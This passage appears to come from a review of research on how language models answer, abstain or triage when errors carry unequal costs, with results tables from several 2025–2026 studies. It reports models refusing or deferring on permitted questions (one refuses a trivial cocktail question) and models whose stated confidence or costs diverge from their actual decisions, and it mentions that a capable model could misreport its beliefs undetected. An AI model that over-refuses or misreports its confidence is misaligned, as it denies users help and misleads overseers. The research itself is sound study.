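If a right answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, a model that is 85% sure should answer when a wrong answer loses 4 points, because the expected score for answering is 0.85 − 0.15 × 4 = 0.25. It should abstain when a wrong answer loses 8 points, because the expected score for answering falls to 0.85 − 0.15 × 8 = −0.35. A model that does the same thing in both cases, with the same question and the same confidence, has therefore made at least one mistake.

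### Too few refusals at high risk, too many at low risk

*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The four-option questions came from medical licensing exams, MMLU (a broad academic test) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Refusing always earned 0. The researchers called a setting high-risk if a blind guess would lose points on average, and low-risk if it would gain them.

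The table shows the six models' average scores on GPQA. Answering every question correctly would score 1, and refusing every question would score 0.

| Right / wrong | Confidence needed | Points not mentioned | Points stated | Task split into steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −8 | 0.89 | −3.66 | −3.47 | −1.31 |
| +1 / −4 | 0.80 | −1.59 | −1.52 | −0.94 |
| +4 / −1 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| +8 / −1 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

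The scores in the third column imply that the models were right about 48% of the time, far below the 89% needed to break even when a wrong answer loses 8 points. Telling them about the penalty barely helped, and they still lost about 3.5 points per question. At low risk they should have answered everything, since even a blind guess gains points on average, but they refused some questions and scored slightly worse than when they weren't told the points.

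Two extreme settings show the same pattern. When a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, refusing was always best, but the models refused only 6% to 42% of the GPQA questions. When a wrong answer lost nothing, the models still refused some questions.

The models' behaviour therefore seems to vary too little with the stakes, with too much answering when they are high and too much refusing when they are low. However, a model that refused at random would produce the same pattern, because the only possible mistake is to answer at +1 / −8 and to refuse at +8 / −1. The losses are also very uneven. At +1 / −8, the models would have gained about 3.5 points per question by refusing everything, while knowing the points at +8 / −1 lowered their score by only 0.01.

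The models could do the arithmetic on its own. Wu and colleagues used 100 different wordings to offer them a pure gamble with the same payoffs, such as choosing among four boxes. When no gain was possible, the models refused the gamble 93% to 99% of the time. They seem to have difficulty combining the skills of answering the question, estimating the chance of being right, and weighing the gain against the loss.

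Giving the models a separate prompt for each skill greatly improved their scores at high risk. Listing the three steps in a single prompt did not help consistently. Two models trained to reason at length also needed the separate prompts. On GPQA at +1 / −8, o3-mini's score rose from −1.74 when the researchers only stated the points to −0.52 when they also split the task into separate prompts, and DeepSeek-R1's rose from −1.41 to −0.23.

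A model can score higher at high risk by responding to the stakes or by refusing more often regardless of them. GPT-4o seems to have responded to the stakes, because its GPQA score rose from −3.21 to −0.05 at high risk (+1 / −8) without falling at low risk (+8 / −1). GPT-4o-mini became more cautious at both risk levels. Its score rose from −4.27 to −0.97 at high risk but fell from 0.32 to 0.14 at low risk.

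Splitting the task did not correct bad confidence estimates. GPT-4o scored −1.12 with a penalty of 4, much worse than its −0.05 with a penalty of 8. This would happen if it usually estimated its confidence at between 0.80 and 0.89, high enough to answer at the smaller penalty but not at the larger one. It was right on only about 52% of these questions, so it may have applied the decision rule correctly to a confidence estimate that was much too high.

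### Almost no abstention at a penalty of 100

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten newer models with penalties from 0.1 to 100 points. They used school maths problems, GPQA Diamond (the hardest GPQA questions), and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of extremely difficult questions. Each model could answer or abstain, and had to state its confidence.

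At a penalty of 100, answering makes sense only with at least 99% confidence. The models still answered almost everything, and their abstention rates hardly changed as the penalty rose. Their stated confidence also changed little, but that was appropriate because a penalty does not affect whether an answer is right.

The next table shows the losses on Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more. Wang and colleagues divided the points by 1 plus the penalty (λ) to make different penalties comparable, so a value of −0.853 at a penalty of 100 would mean losing about 86 points per question. The last column shows what each model would have scored if a program had applied the correct threshold to its stated confidence.

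| Model | Average confidence | Own decisions | Threshold applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | −0.853 | −0.169 |

Abstaining on every question would have scored 0, which is better than every figure in the table. GPT-5-nano answered with an average confidence of 51% when it needed more than 90%, so its main fault was deciding to answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash also decided badly, but correcting its decisions still left a loss of 0.462 because it was often very confident and wrong.

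GPQA Diamond gives cleaner evidence of a faulty decision rule, because some models were fairly well calibrated on it. GPT-5-mini's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 9 percentage points on average. But at high penalties, only 16% of its decisions were consistent with its own confidence. Applying the threshold to its confidence would have raised its score from −0.181 to 0.007.

The prompt may have encouraged some of this. It listed the score for abstaining but also instructed the models to provide their "best answer", which a model could treat as an instruction to answer. Wang and colleagues also tried a version that instructed models to abstain if they were not confident enough. This made almost no difference, but the prompt still included the request for a best answer.

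### Permission to abstain and the price of an error

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effect of offering abstention from the effect of the points awarded for it. The main tests used 12 versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on short factual questions. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one earned 0 and abstaining earned t. The prompt also told the model to abstain if its chance of being right was below t. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the earlier rule, with a penalty of t / (1 − t) for a wrong answer.

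At t = 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of the questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. With that line in place, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points when t rose from 0.5 to 0.9, even though this multiplied the penalty by nine. Abstention had little room to rise in these models, but it rose by at most 3.4 points in four others that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions.

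The same models could therefore be too bold or too cautious. Without the extra line, all 12 scored worse at t = 0.75 than they would have by always abstaining. With it, they answered about 7% of the questions at t = 0.5. Moon found that if they had answered whenever their recalibrated confidence passed a threshold, they would have answered 46% of those questions and been right on 71% of the ones they answered.

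In another test, Moon told the models how likely their answer was to be right, so they did not need to estimate it. The 12 models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Poor confidence estimates therefore cannot fully explain why the models followed the threshold so little, although some models' decisions also depended partly on their own assessment of the answer.

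Larger models respond more to the stated threshold. According to Moon, four leading models tested in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) abstained more as the threshold t rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored worse than they would have by always abstaining. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o and three other models to choose an answer, rate their confidence, and abstain if it was below a given threshold. The models abstained more as the threshold rose. The researchers also altered the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less when they raised its confidence and more when they lowered it.

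These results rule out the simplest account, that models have no usable confidence estimates or never act on them. They also show some compression. Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of Kumaran and colleagues' questions at a threshold of 10%, even though a random guess among the four options has a 25% chance of being right. The stronger response to thresholds may come from the larger models, or from instructions that take the model through the decision step by step, as Wu and colleagues' separate prompts did.

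### Costs that models must judge for themselves

In ordinary use, nobody tells a model how many points a mistake would lose. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 15,000 questions its own penalty for a mistake but did not show the penalties to the models. Half of the questions have answers, and the other half lack necessary information or rest on a false premise, so the model should refuse or point out the problem.

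To set the costs, language models compared the questions in groups of four and picked the ones where a wrong answer would do the most and the least harm. Lei and colleagues combined these choices into a severity score η for each question, then set its cost at

L = 2 × exp(η − median η)

The cost of an error ranges from 0.07 to 105. The median was set at 2 because people often weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains. An error costs 14.6 on a question about which drug to give a woman with trembling hands, and 0.9 on one about the body symmetry of an obscure species.

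Twenty-five people made the same kind of comparison for 1,500 of the questions, and their ranking correlated with the models' at 0.71. This supports the order of the costs more than their size, since none of the judges said that a wrong answer about the drug was 14.6 times as bad as a correct answer was good.

A correct answer or a justified refusal earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L, and an unnecessary refusal loses 2. If a question has an answer, the model should give one when its chance of being right is at least

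(L − 2) / (1 + L)

This is 0 at the median cost, so for half the questions even a wild guess is no worse than an unnecessary refusal. It is 0.81 at a cost of 14.6.

The overall score, UtilityAUC, starts from a refusal to every question and replaces the refusals with the model's responses, beginning with those the model ranks highest. It averages the points along the way and rescales the result to run from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). In the main comparison of 20 models, the ranking only put answers ahead of refusals.

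| Model | Right on answerable questions | Right to refuse | UtilityAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% (10th) | 91.9% | 0.823 (1st) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9% (2nd) | 86.6% | 0.813 (3rd) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70.0% (3rd) | 81.9% | 0.779 (4th) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54.7% (20th) | 87.5% | 0.751 (10th) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% (1st) | 62.4% | 0.730 (14th) |

GPT-5.6 Sol ranks first on accuracy but fourteenth on utility. The rankings change mainly because ordinary accuracy leaves out the questions a model should refuse, not because of the error costs. Averaging the two percentages without any costs puts the same eight models at the top as UtilityAUC does, and ranks GPT-5.6 Sol second from last.

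Lei and colleagues compared models across subjects and found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash each kept a fairly stable tendency to answer or refuse, even where mistakes are more serious. Each tendency therefore suits some stakes and not others. GPT-5.6 Sol recommended propranolol for the woman with trembling hands, although the question gave no diagnosis. Gemini refused to answer that question, but it also refused to say what kind of drink two items were, even though the text called both cocktails.

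Asking models to think about the stakes did not reliably help. In three of the four models tested, an instruction to first assess the consequences of a mistake produced lower utility than a general instruction to answer only when confident. GPT-5.6 Luna's utility was 0.630 with no extra instruction, 0.642 when told to assess the consequences, and 0.699 when told to answer only when confident. Longer reasoning also had mixed effects, because it made the models answer more of the questions they should have refused.

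### Clinical costs in both directions

A test that only raises the penalty for wrong answers cannot distinguish a model that understands the penalty from one that becomes more cautious whenever the prompt contains a large number. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by varying the penalties for both kinds of error. Four models classified 768 women as at HIGH or LOW risk of developing diabetes, using records that included age, blood glucose and body mass index. The prompt used one of three wordings to say that missing a future case was up to 20 times as bad as a false alarm, or the reverse.

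The researchers first trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. These predicted which women would develop diabetes about as well as standard statistical methods, scoring between 0.81 and 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. Other classifiers identified which error the prompt had described as worse. In the early layers, which largely record the input, they could have relied on word order, which differed between the two kinds of prompt. But the information was also present, in weaker form, in the later layers where the decision took shape.

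The models seldom used the stated costs correctly. A model should move towards HIGH when the cost of a missed case rises from 2 to 20 times that of a false alarm, and towards LOW when the cost of a false alarm rises in the same way. The table shows the average change in the log-odds of HIGH for some of the 12 pairs of model and wording.

| Model and wording | Missed case made worse (should be positive) | False alarm made worse (should be negative) |
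|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, original | +0.71 | −0.24 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, original | +0.46 | −0.67 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, "more serious" | −1.45 | +0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | +0.07 | +0.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, "more serious" | −0.42 | −0.51 |

Only the first two pairs in the table responded correctly to both costs. Llama 8B moved towards HIGH whichever error became worse, as if responding to the size of the number rather than its meaning. Qwen 32B responded correctly to "the cost of a false negative", but when the prompt called a missed diagnosis "20-fold more serious" instead of 2-fold, it moved the wrong way for nearly every patient.

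The count of 2 in 12 depends partly on which costs the researchers compared. When the larger cost was 10 instead of 20, the average changes had the right signs in four of the 12 pairs, including all three wordings for Llama 70B. The two smaller models failed with every wording in both comparisons. All four models are old and had to reply with one word, so the results may not apply to models that can reason before answering.

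Without stated costs, the models leaned towards caution. They labelled 88% to 98% of the women who developed diabetes as HIGH, and 51% to 72% of those who did not.

### When a fixed threshold produces a middle action

A model that ignores the stated costs applies the same decision threshold every time, which can produce a middle action on an ordered scale. For the milder patient in the earlier triage example, the right action is B at equal costs, C at a cost ratio of 5 to 1 and D at 20 to 1. A model that always acts as if the ratio were 5 to 1 answers C each time, which is one level too high in the first case and one too low in the last. It appears to favor the middle even if its probabilities are exactly right.

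The same habit could cause errors at both ends of a triage scale in a single test if the right ratio differs between patients. Sending a patient with a sore throat home when they needed a doctor usually does little harm, while telling a patient with a severe asthma attack to wait could be fatal. A model that uses a ratio of 5 to 1 for both patients, treating too little care as five times as bad as too much, might send too many people with sore throats to the doctor and too few with severe asthma attacks to hospital. ChatGPT Health made both of these errors, but we can't tell from its results whether this was the reason.

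A model with only two actions has no middle one to choose, so if it doesn't adjust to the penalties for errors, it takes its default action. The default was answering in Wang and colleagues' test, abstaining in Moon's test with the extra line, and HIGH in the diabetes test. When the possible answers have no order, as in a choice between diseases, a model that answers by default will give its most probable guess however high the penalty. Insensitivity to penalties is therefore at least as much a reason to expect confident guessing as to expect moderation.

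None of these experiments combined stated costs with a graded set of actions, so they support this explanation of middle actions only indirectly. Triage prompts with stated cost ratios, and models fine-tuned on stated costs, provide more direct tests.

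## Inferring the error costs a model acts on

When nobody states the cost of each error, a model still acts at some level of risk, and researchers can infer the relative costs from that level. They ask the model how likely a patient is to need emergency care, ask in a separate conversation whether the patient should go, and repeat this for many patients. The probability at which the model starts recommending emergency care gives its implied cost ratio. In principle, this can distinguish a bad probability estimate from a bad decision threshold.

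### From decisions to a cost ratio

At the decision threshold p*, sending the patient and holding back have the same expected cost. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

cFN / cFP = (1 − p*) / p*

If a model starts sending patients to emergency care once it puts the probability of an emergency at 0.25, the ratio is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, so the model behaves as if missing an emergency were three times as bad as a false alarm. With a threshold of 0.75, it behaves as if a false alarm were three times as bad as a missed emergency.

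A single decision only sets a limit on the ratio of error costs. Sending a patient at 0.30 implies a ratio of at least 2.3, and holding back a patient at 0.20 implies a ratio of at most 4. Clear cases narrow the range very little, because sending a patient at 0.99 is right at any ratio above 1 to 99. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) calls this inference inverse decision theory and examines how much it depends on the decisions being uncertain.

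Models do not switch cleanly at one probability, so researchers fit a choice model, a formula for how often the model should take each action. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, borrowed a standard one from economics. With two actions it becomes

log-odds of sending = cFN × p − cFP × (1 − p)

A program then finds the costs that make the observed decisions most probable. The table shows how often two models with the same cost ratio would send patients.

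| Cost of a missed case and a false alarm | p = 0.15 | p = 0.25 | p = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| 15 and 5 | 12% | 50% | 88% |

Both models have a threshold of 0.25, but the second follows it more consistently. Its larger costs could mean that it treats both errors as more serious, or only that its choices are less random. Its decisions are consistent with either explanation, so the method identifies the ratio of the costs but not their size.

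The method also assumes that the costs are the same for every patient, because costs that varied freely could explain any set of decisions. But a model might reasonably treat a missed stroke as worse than a missed asthma attack. A fitted ratio is therefore an average over the cases in the test, and a different mix of illnesses could change it.

### Whether stated probabilities are the ones behind the decisions

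Any consistent error in the stated probabilities also distorts the inferred ratio. Suppose a model switches actions when the probability it acts on is 0.20, but it reports that probability as 0.40. A researcher will infer a ratio of 1.5 to 1, although the model's actions reflect a ratio of 4 to 1.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) tested whether the probabilities a model reports contain all the information the model has about the outcome. Suppose a model reports a 0.30 probability of disease for each of 100 patients and diagnoses the disease in 40 of them. If the disease is more common among those 40 than among the other 60, the decisions used information that the reported probability left out. This happened in all 16 combinations of four models and four medical tasks, and recalibrating the probabilities did not fix it.

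The probabilities usually left out a modest amount of information. Knowing the model's decision as well as its probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's true condition by about 5% to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Passing the test would not prove the reports honest, because a capable model could misreport its beliefs without being detected.

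A later study, Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), is more encouraging about the strongest models. They asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. From some of a model's answers about a case, they inferred a single hidden belief and used it to predict the model's other answers. One stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of the belief inferred from all the other answers for the best models, but was a much poorer summary for weaker ones.

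Asking for the probability in a separate conversation stops the stated number from influencing the decision, but the model then has to reason about the case again from scratch. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 start reasoning about the same case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each start. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the starts. The probability a model reports in one conversation may therefore differ from the one behind its decision in another.

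Random differences of this kind have little effect on the fitted cost ratios when there are many cases. In the diagnosis study, Yamin and colleagues added random noise that shifted the stated probabilities by about 10% on average, and the ratios for the models' ordinary decisions changed by at most 2.5%. Averaging five reports for each patient changed the ratios by less than 2%. Neither check would detect a model that consistently reports a probability of 0.40 when it acts on 0.20.

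### Four diagnosis tasks

The diagnosis study, from May 2026, tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning. The models judged whether patients had structural heart disease or diabetes, whether a child had a fever, and whether a crying baby had colic. They could diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer.

Deferring is the middle action here because it suits intermediate probabilities. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed case costs 3 and deferring costs 0.5. Ruling the condition out is best below a probability of 0.17, diagnosing it is best above 0.50, and deferring is best in between. If deferring costs only 0.1, it is best from 0.03 to 0.90. Together, the two switching points determine the ratio of the missed-case cost to the false-alarm cost and the relative cost of deferring.

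To measure consistency, Yamin and colleagues calculated the best action for each patient from the model's stated probability and its fitted costs, and checked whether the model had taken it. They also asked each model for suitable costs, in general and for individual patients, and repeated the check with those costs. For the results in the last column, the decision prompt included the model's own probability estimate.

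| Model | Fitted costs | Model's general costs | Model's costs for each patient | Fitted costs, probability in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 24.2% | 28.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 58.0% | 57.9% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 32.4% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 60.4% | 85.0% |

The fitted costs matched 61% to 82% of ordinary decisions. Picking one of the three actions at random would match about a third, so the models were better than chance but only fairly consistent. The costs the models output when prompted for them matched only 24% to 60%, and usually rated a missed case as worse, relative to a false alarm, than the fitted costs did.

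Yamin and colleagues conclude that models describe their own objectives poorly, but they asked models what the relative costs "should be", not which costs the models were using. A model could answer that question sincerely and still not act on its answer. The mismatch between stated costs and decisions shows that a developer should not rely on stated costs to predict decisions, but it is weaker evidence that models cannot describe how they decide.

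High consistency can also be misleading. In some tasks, models deferred for almost every patient. A deferral cost close to zero explains those decisions almost perfectly, whatever the models' reasons for deferring. Such frequent deferral looks like a strong pull toward the middle action. The models deferred less when the prompt included a probability, which Yamin and colleagues interpret as a change in the costs the models act on.

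Another possible cause is that some models copied the sample answer included in each prompt to show the required format. In the ordinary prompt, the sample answer was that the model could not decide, while in the prompts with a probability it was that the model could. Running the ordinary prompt with each sample answer in turn would show how much of the deferral came from the sample answer.

### How well prompts moved the costs

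Yamin and colleagues next told the models which costs to use and fitted the ratios again. The ratios usually moved in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to shift its ratio by 80% to 120% of the required amount. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning tended to shift its ratio too little, and Llama too much. The ratios moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. This happened most often with DeepSeek-R1.

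The fitted costs were still useful for predicting what a prompt would achieve. The researchers calculated how much each model's losses would fall if it adopted the stated costs perfectly, and this had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual fall. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they instead used the costs fitted to the model's decisions after the prompt. The higher figure is partly circular, because it uses the new decisions to predict the losses from those same decisions, but it suggests that the main problem was that models didn't fully adopt the stated costs.

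When models were given the true probability, the correlation between the predicted and actual improvement in their decisions was −0.26. The predictions assumed that a model's beliefs and error costs are fully separate, so that correcting the beliefs leaves the costs unchanged. A prompt meant to correct a model's beliefs can therefore also change how it appears to weigh errors.

Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models were also sensitive to how a prompt expressed the costs. They gave each model the same instruction as a probability threshold, as a pair of error costs, and as a bet. For example, acting above a 33% probability is equivalent to treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to accepting a bet at 2 to 1. GPT-5.6 Terra's fitted thresholds were close to the instructed ones in all three forms. The thresholds of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B were further off and varied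 with the form, and models often required a higher probability when acting meant placing a bet. For such models, the fitted cost ratio partly reflects the prompt's wording. Yamin and colleagues have since tried fine-tuning models to follow stated costs more reliably.

### Reanalysing the ChatGPT Health cases

In July 2026, Yamin and colleagues applied the method to triage, using the cases from the ChatGPT Health test. They reduced the four levels to one question, whether the patient needed the emergency department now. For the main comparison, they excluded patients on the border between C and D, leaving 64 responses about emergencies and 512 about other patients.

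ChatGPT Health caught 48% of the emergencies and raised false alarms for about 10% of the other patients. The comparison models, which included GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5, caught 94% to 100% of emergencies and had false alarm rates of 12% to 28%. If one missed emergency counts as much as five false alarms, ChatGPT Health's 33 missed emergencies and roughly 50 false alarms give a total error cost of about 215. A model with the worst of the comparison models' rates, 94% caught and 28% false alarms, would have a total of about 163.

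Every model that Yamin and colleagues tested ranked the patients well, including GPT-5-mini, which reportedly runs ChatGPT Health. The area under the curve, which is the chance that a model assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen emergency than to a randomly chosen non-emergency, was between 0.95 and 0.99. Random guessing would score 0.5. Yamin and colleagues therefore attribute most of the difference in triage performance to how the models weigh the two errors, and much less to medical ability.

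The ranking result is based on few patients, because all 64 emergency responses are about the same two people. On a wider set of 1,248 cases, the area under the curve was lower, ranging from 0.88 to 0.94 for the models using high reasoning. That set added the textbook emergencies, but it also counted patients on the border between C and D as emergencies, even though the original physicians had accepted a wait of 24 to 48 hours for them.

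Yamin and colleagues argue that a model's default behaviour reflects an unstated value judgment. They fitted default cost ratios for six models, each at three levels of reasoning, and the ratios varied widely. A hospital that switched models or changed the reasoning setting could unintentionally change how many emergencies it missed. They recommend that prompts state the intended priorities, that evaluators test models at several cost ratios, and that a system without stated priorities either ask for them or apply a declared default that favours safety.

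This argument holds even if a model has no stable values, because any rule for sending patients to hospital trades one error against the other. The stronger idea that each model has a single cost ratio of its own calls for more caution, because small changes to the prompt altered the fitted costs in the diagnosis study. The triage decisions were more regular, and a single ratio generally reproduced 80% to 100% of them.

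### What the reanalysis can say about ChatGPT Health

Yamin and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health because the version in the original test is no longer available and OpenAI has not published its instructions or safeguards. They used GPT-5-mini's probabilities as a substitute, partly because its decisions matched the published ones more closely than any other model's. Nobody has collected ChatGPT Health's own probabilities of an emergency, so its inferred cost ratio relies on GPT-5-mini's.

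The fitted default ratios also complicate the explanation, because all of them favoured safety moderately or strongly, including GPT-5-mini's, yet ChatGPT Health behaved as if avoiding unnecessary visits mattered most. Its instructions or the answer format may have made it less cautious. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels, while GPT-5-mini answered yes or no to going to the emergency department, so GPT-5-mini had no intermediate option like C.

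Probabilities that are too low could also reconcile the two findings. Suppose a model gives each patient in a group a 0.15 probability of being an emergency, when half of them are, and sends only patients above 0.20. Its implied ratio is 4 to 1 in favour of safety, but it sends none of the group. A high rate of missed emergencies therefore does not by itself show that a model gives them little weight. Most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated.

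ChatGPT Health's results also fell below the curve, which shows the best combinations of caught emergencies and false alarms that different thresholds could achieve with GPT-5-mini's probabilities. At ChatGPT Health's false alarm rate, applying a threshold to those probabilities would have caught more than 48% of emergencies. No single cost ratio can explain that gap, and Yamin and colleagues suggest that the service may not have applied one consistently.

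The results for individual patients support this suggestion. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the service sent the patient with facial weakness to the emergency department in 22 of 32 responses, but the patient with asthma in only 4 of 32. Changing a single threshold cannot change which of two patients is sent there more often. Either the service rated the facial weakness as more likely to be an emergency, which is an error of medical judgment according to the answer key, or it gave more weight to a possible stroke than to a severe asthma attack.

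### Stating 5 to 1 or 10 to 1

Yamin and colleagues then told the models how much worse one error was than the other, using seven ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. At 5:1 or 10:1, the share of emergencies that GPT-5-mini sent to hospital rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. On the wider set of cases, the share rose by roughly 30%, with a marginal increase in unnecessary referrals.

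Lowering a threshold usually adds some false alarms, so an improvement with no added false alarms suggests that the prompt did more than shift the threshold. The prompt also included a statement that the model had training in decision analysis and an instruction to minimise expected cost using the probabilities. These may have helped the model use its own estimates more consistently. Comparing prompts that differ only in the cost ratio better isolates the effect of the costs, and the models that could reason before answering generally responded to the ratio.

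GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning followed the stated ratios closely over most of the range, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models without reasoning hardly responded to them. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always adjusted in the right direction but by too little, especially when the prompt called a missed emergency 100 times as bad as a false alarm or only a tenth as bad.

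The Claude models' muted response means that they act on more moderate cost ratios than their instructions call for. They would send too few patients when told to be extremely cautious and too many when told to avoid unnecessary visits. Some underreaction to the second instruction may be desirable, since few clinics would want a model to treat an unnecessary visit as ten times as bad as a missed emergency. Underreacting to the instruction to be extremely cautious is harder to defend. Responses at moderate ratios such as 5 to 1 matter more in practice than those at the extremes.

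These results are much better than those of Wang and colleagues, whose models hardly responded to stated penalties. Differences between the tasks could explain this. The triage prompt gave the cost of both errors and told the model to minimise expected cost, while the earlier prompt asked for a "best answer". Sending a patient to hospital is also an ordinary recommendation, whereas abstaining means giving no answer.

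### Setting the threshold outside the model

A hospital can avoid relying on the model to follow the ratio. It collects cases that its own clinicians have reviewed, asks the model for the probability of an emergency in each, and finds the threshold with the lowest total cost. Suppose it wants a ratio of 5 to 1 and has 200 reviewed cases, including 20 emergencies, with these results:

| Threshold | Missed emergencies | False alarms | Total cost at 5 to 1 |
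|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 8 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.08 | 2 | 25 | 35 |
| 0.04 | 1 | 50 | 55 |

The standard threshold for a ratio of 5 to 1 is 0.17, but 0.08 works better here because the model's probabilities are too low. A program can apply the 0.08 threshold to the model's stated probability for each new patient. Alternatively, the hospital can put a ratio of 11.5 to 1 (0.92 / 0.08) in the prompt to get the decisions it wants at 5 to 1.

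An external threshold works even for models that don't adjust to stated costs, provided they rank patients well and the link between their stated probabilities and real emergencies stays the same. A model update could break that link, so the hospital would need to set the threshold again. The threshold also discards any information that affects the model's decisions but not its stated probability. The earlier tests suggest that this loss is small for the strongest models.

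Yamin and colleagues chose their best thresholds on the same cases they used to measure performance, which tends to make results look better than they would be on new patients. The main comparison had two emergency patients, so a threshold could suit both and fail on a third. A local sample would need to include many kinds of emergency.

### One cost ratio and four levels

The reanalysis can explain some missed emergencies by a low cost ratio, but it leaves out the over-triage of home-care patients, which is the other half of the pattern that led Ramaswamy and colleagues to propose central tendency bias. The reanalysis merges the four triage levels into two, so A, B and C all count as "not the emergency department", and all 83 responses that over-triaged home-care patients count as correct.

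A single low ratio would make those errors rarer, so the service would need the combination described earlier of a high ratio for leaving A and a low one for reaching D. Suppose a model leaves A once the chance that the patient belongs higher exceeds 0.05, a ratio of 19 to 1, but chooses D only once the chance of an emergency exceeds 0.40, a ratio of 1.5 to 1. It would assign B to a patient with a 0.90 chance of belonging at A and a 0.08 chance of belonging at B. It would assign C to the first patient in the earlier triage example, who has a 0.25 chance of belonging at D. If the correct ratio is a constant 5 to 1, both choices are wrong, even though the model's probabilities are exactly right.

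A four-level version of the method could test this. It would first need the model's probability for each of the four levels, because the probability of an emergency is little help in judging whether a patient can stay at home. A single severity score would not be enough either, because a patient who certainly belongs at C could have the same score as one who is equally likely to belong at B or D, and the two may need different actions.

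The number of costs is also a problem. Four actions and four true levels allow 12 kinds of error, which leaves 11 ratios to estimate. If each wrong level simply adds to the cost, as in the earlier examples, three ratios are enough, one for each step up the scale. Smolin and Wilder already fit several switching points to answers on a five-point scale, although their formula assumes a single yes-or-no question behind them. The main explanations then predict different results:

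| Explanation | Stated probabilities | Ratio for leaving A | Ratio for reaching D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost ratio throughout | accurate | low | low |
| Different costs at each end | accurate | high | low |
| Central tendency in the estimates | too high for B and C | about the same as for D | about the same as for A |

The test would need many different patients near each step. The original had too few, with four home-care scenarios and two clear emergencies. The new test would also need the missing "today" level between C and D.

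Even then, a model that avoids the first and last options would look the same as one with different costs at each end. Researchers could tell the two apart by adding a level above D, such as "call an ambulance", so that the emergency department is no longer the last option. If the model then recommended the emergency department at a lower probability, it would have been avoiding D because of its place on the scale. Researchers could also state the costs separately for each step. For example, telling a model that unnecessary appointments are very costly should move home-care patients from B to A without changing its recommendations for emergencies.

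## Training models to act on unequal error costs

Developers can train a model towards more accurate beliefs, towards a fixed cautious rule, or towards a general rule that applies whatever costs the prompt states. Suppose a patient has a 0.25 chance of needing the emergency department, and a missed emergency is five times as bad as a false alarm, so the model should send the patient if the chance is above 0.17. A model that puts the chance at 0.10 needs more accurate beliefs, while one that puts it at 0.25 but sends patients only above 0.50 has the wrong rule. Training the second model to use a fixed threshold of 0.17 would correct its advice to this patient. But if a clinic decides that a missed emergency is only twice as bad as a false alarm, the threshold rises to 0.33, and the model with the fixed rule will still send the patient, whereas a model that has learned the general rule will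 use the new threshold and not send them.

| Training target | Can fix | Cannot fix |
|---|---|---|
| Better beliefs | misjudged probabilities | a rule that ignores the costs |
| Fixed cautious rule | too many missed cases at one cost ratio | a change in the ratio |
| General rule | failure to follow stated costs | wrong probabilities, or costs that nobody has stated |

### Rewarding honest confidence

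Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer together with its confidence, q, between 0 and 1. The reward was

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

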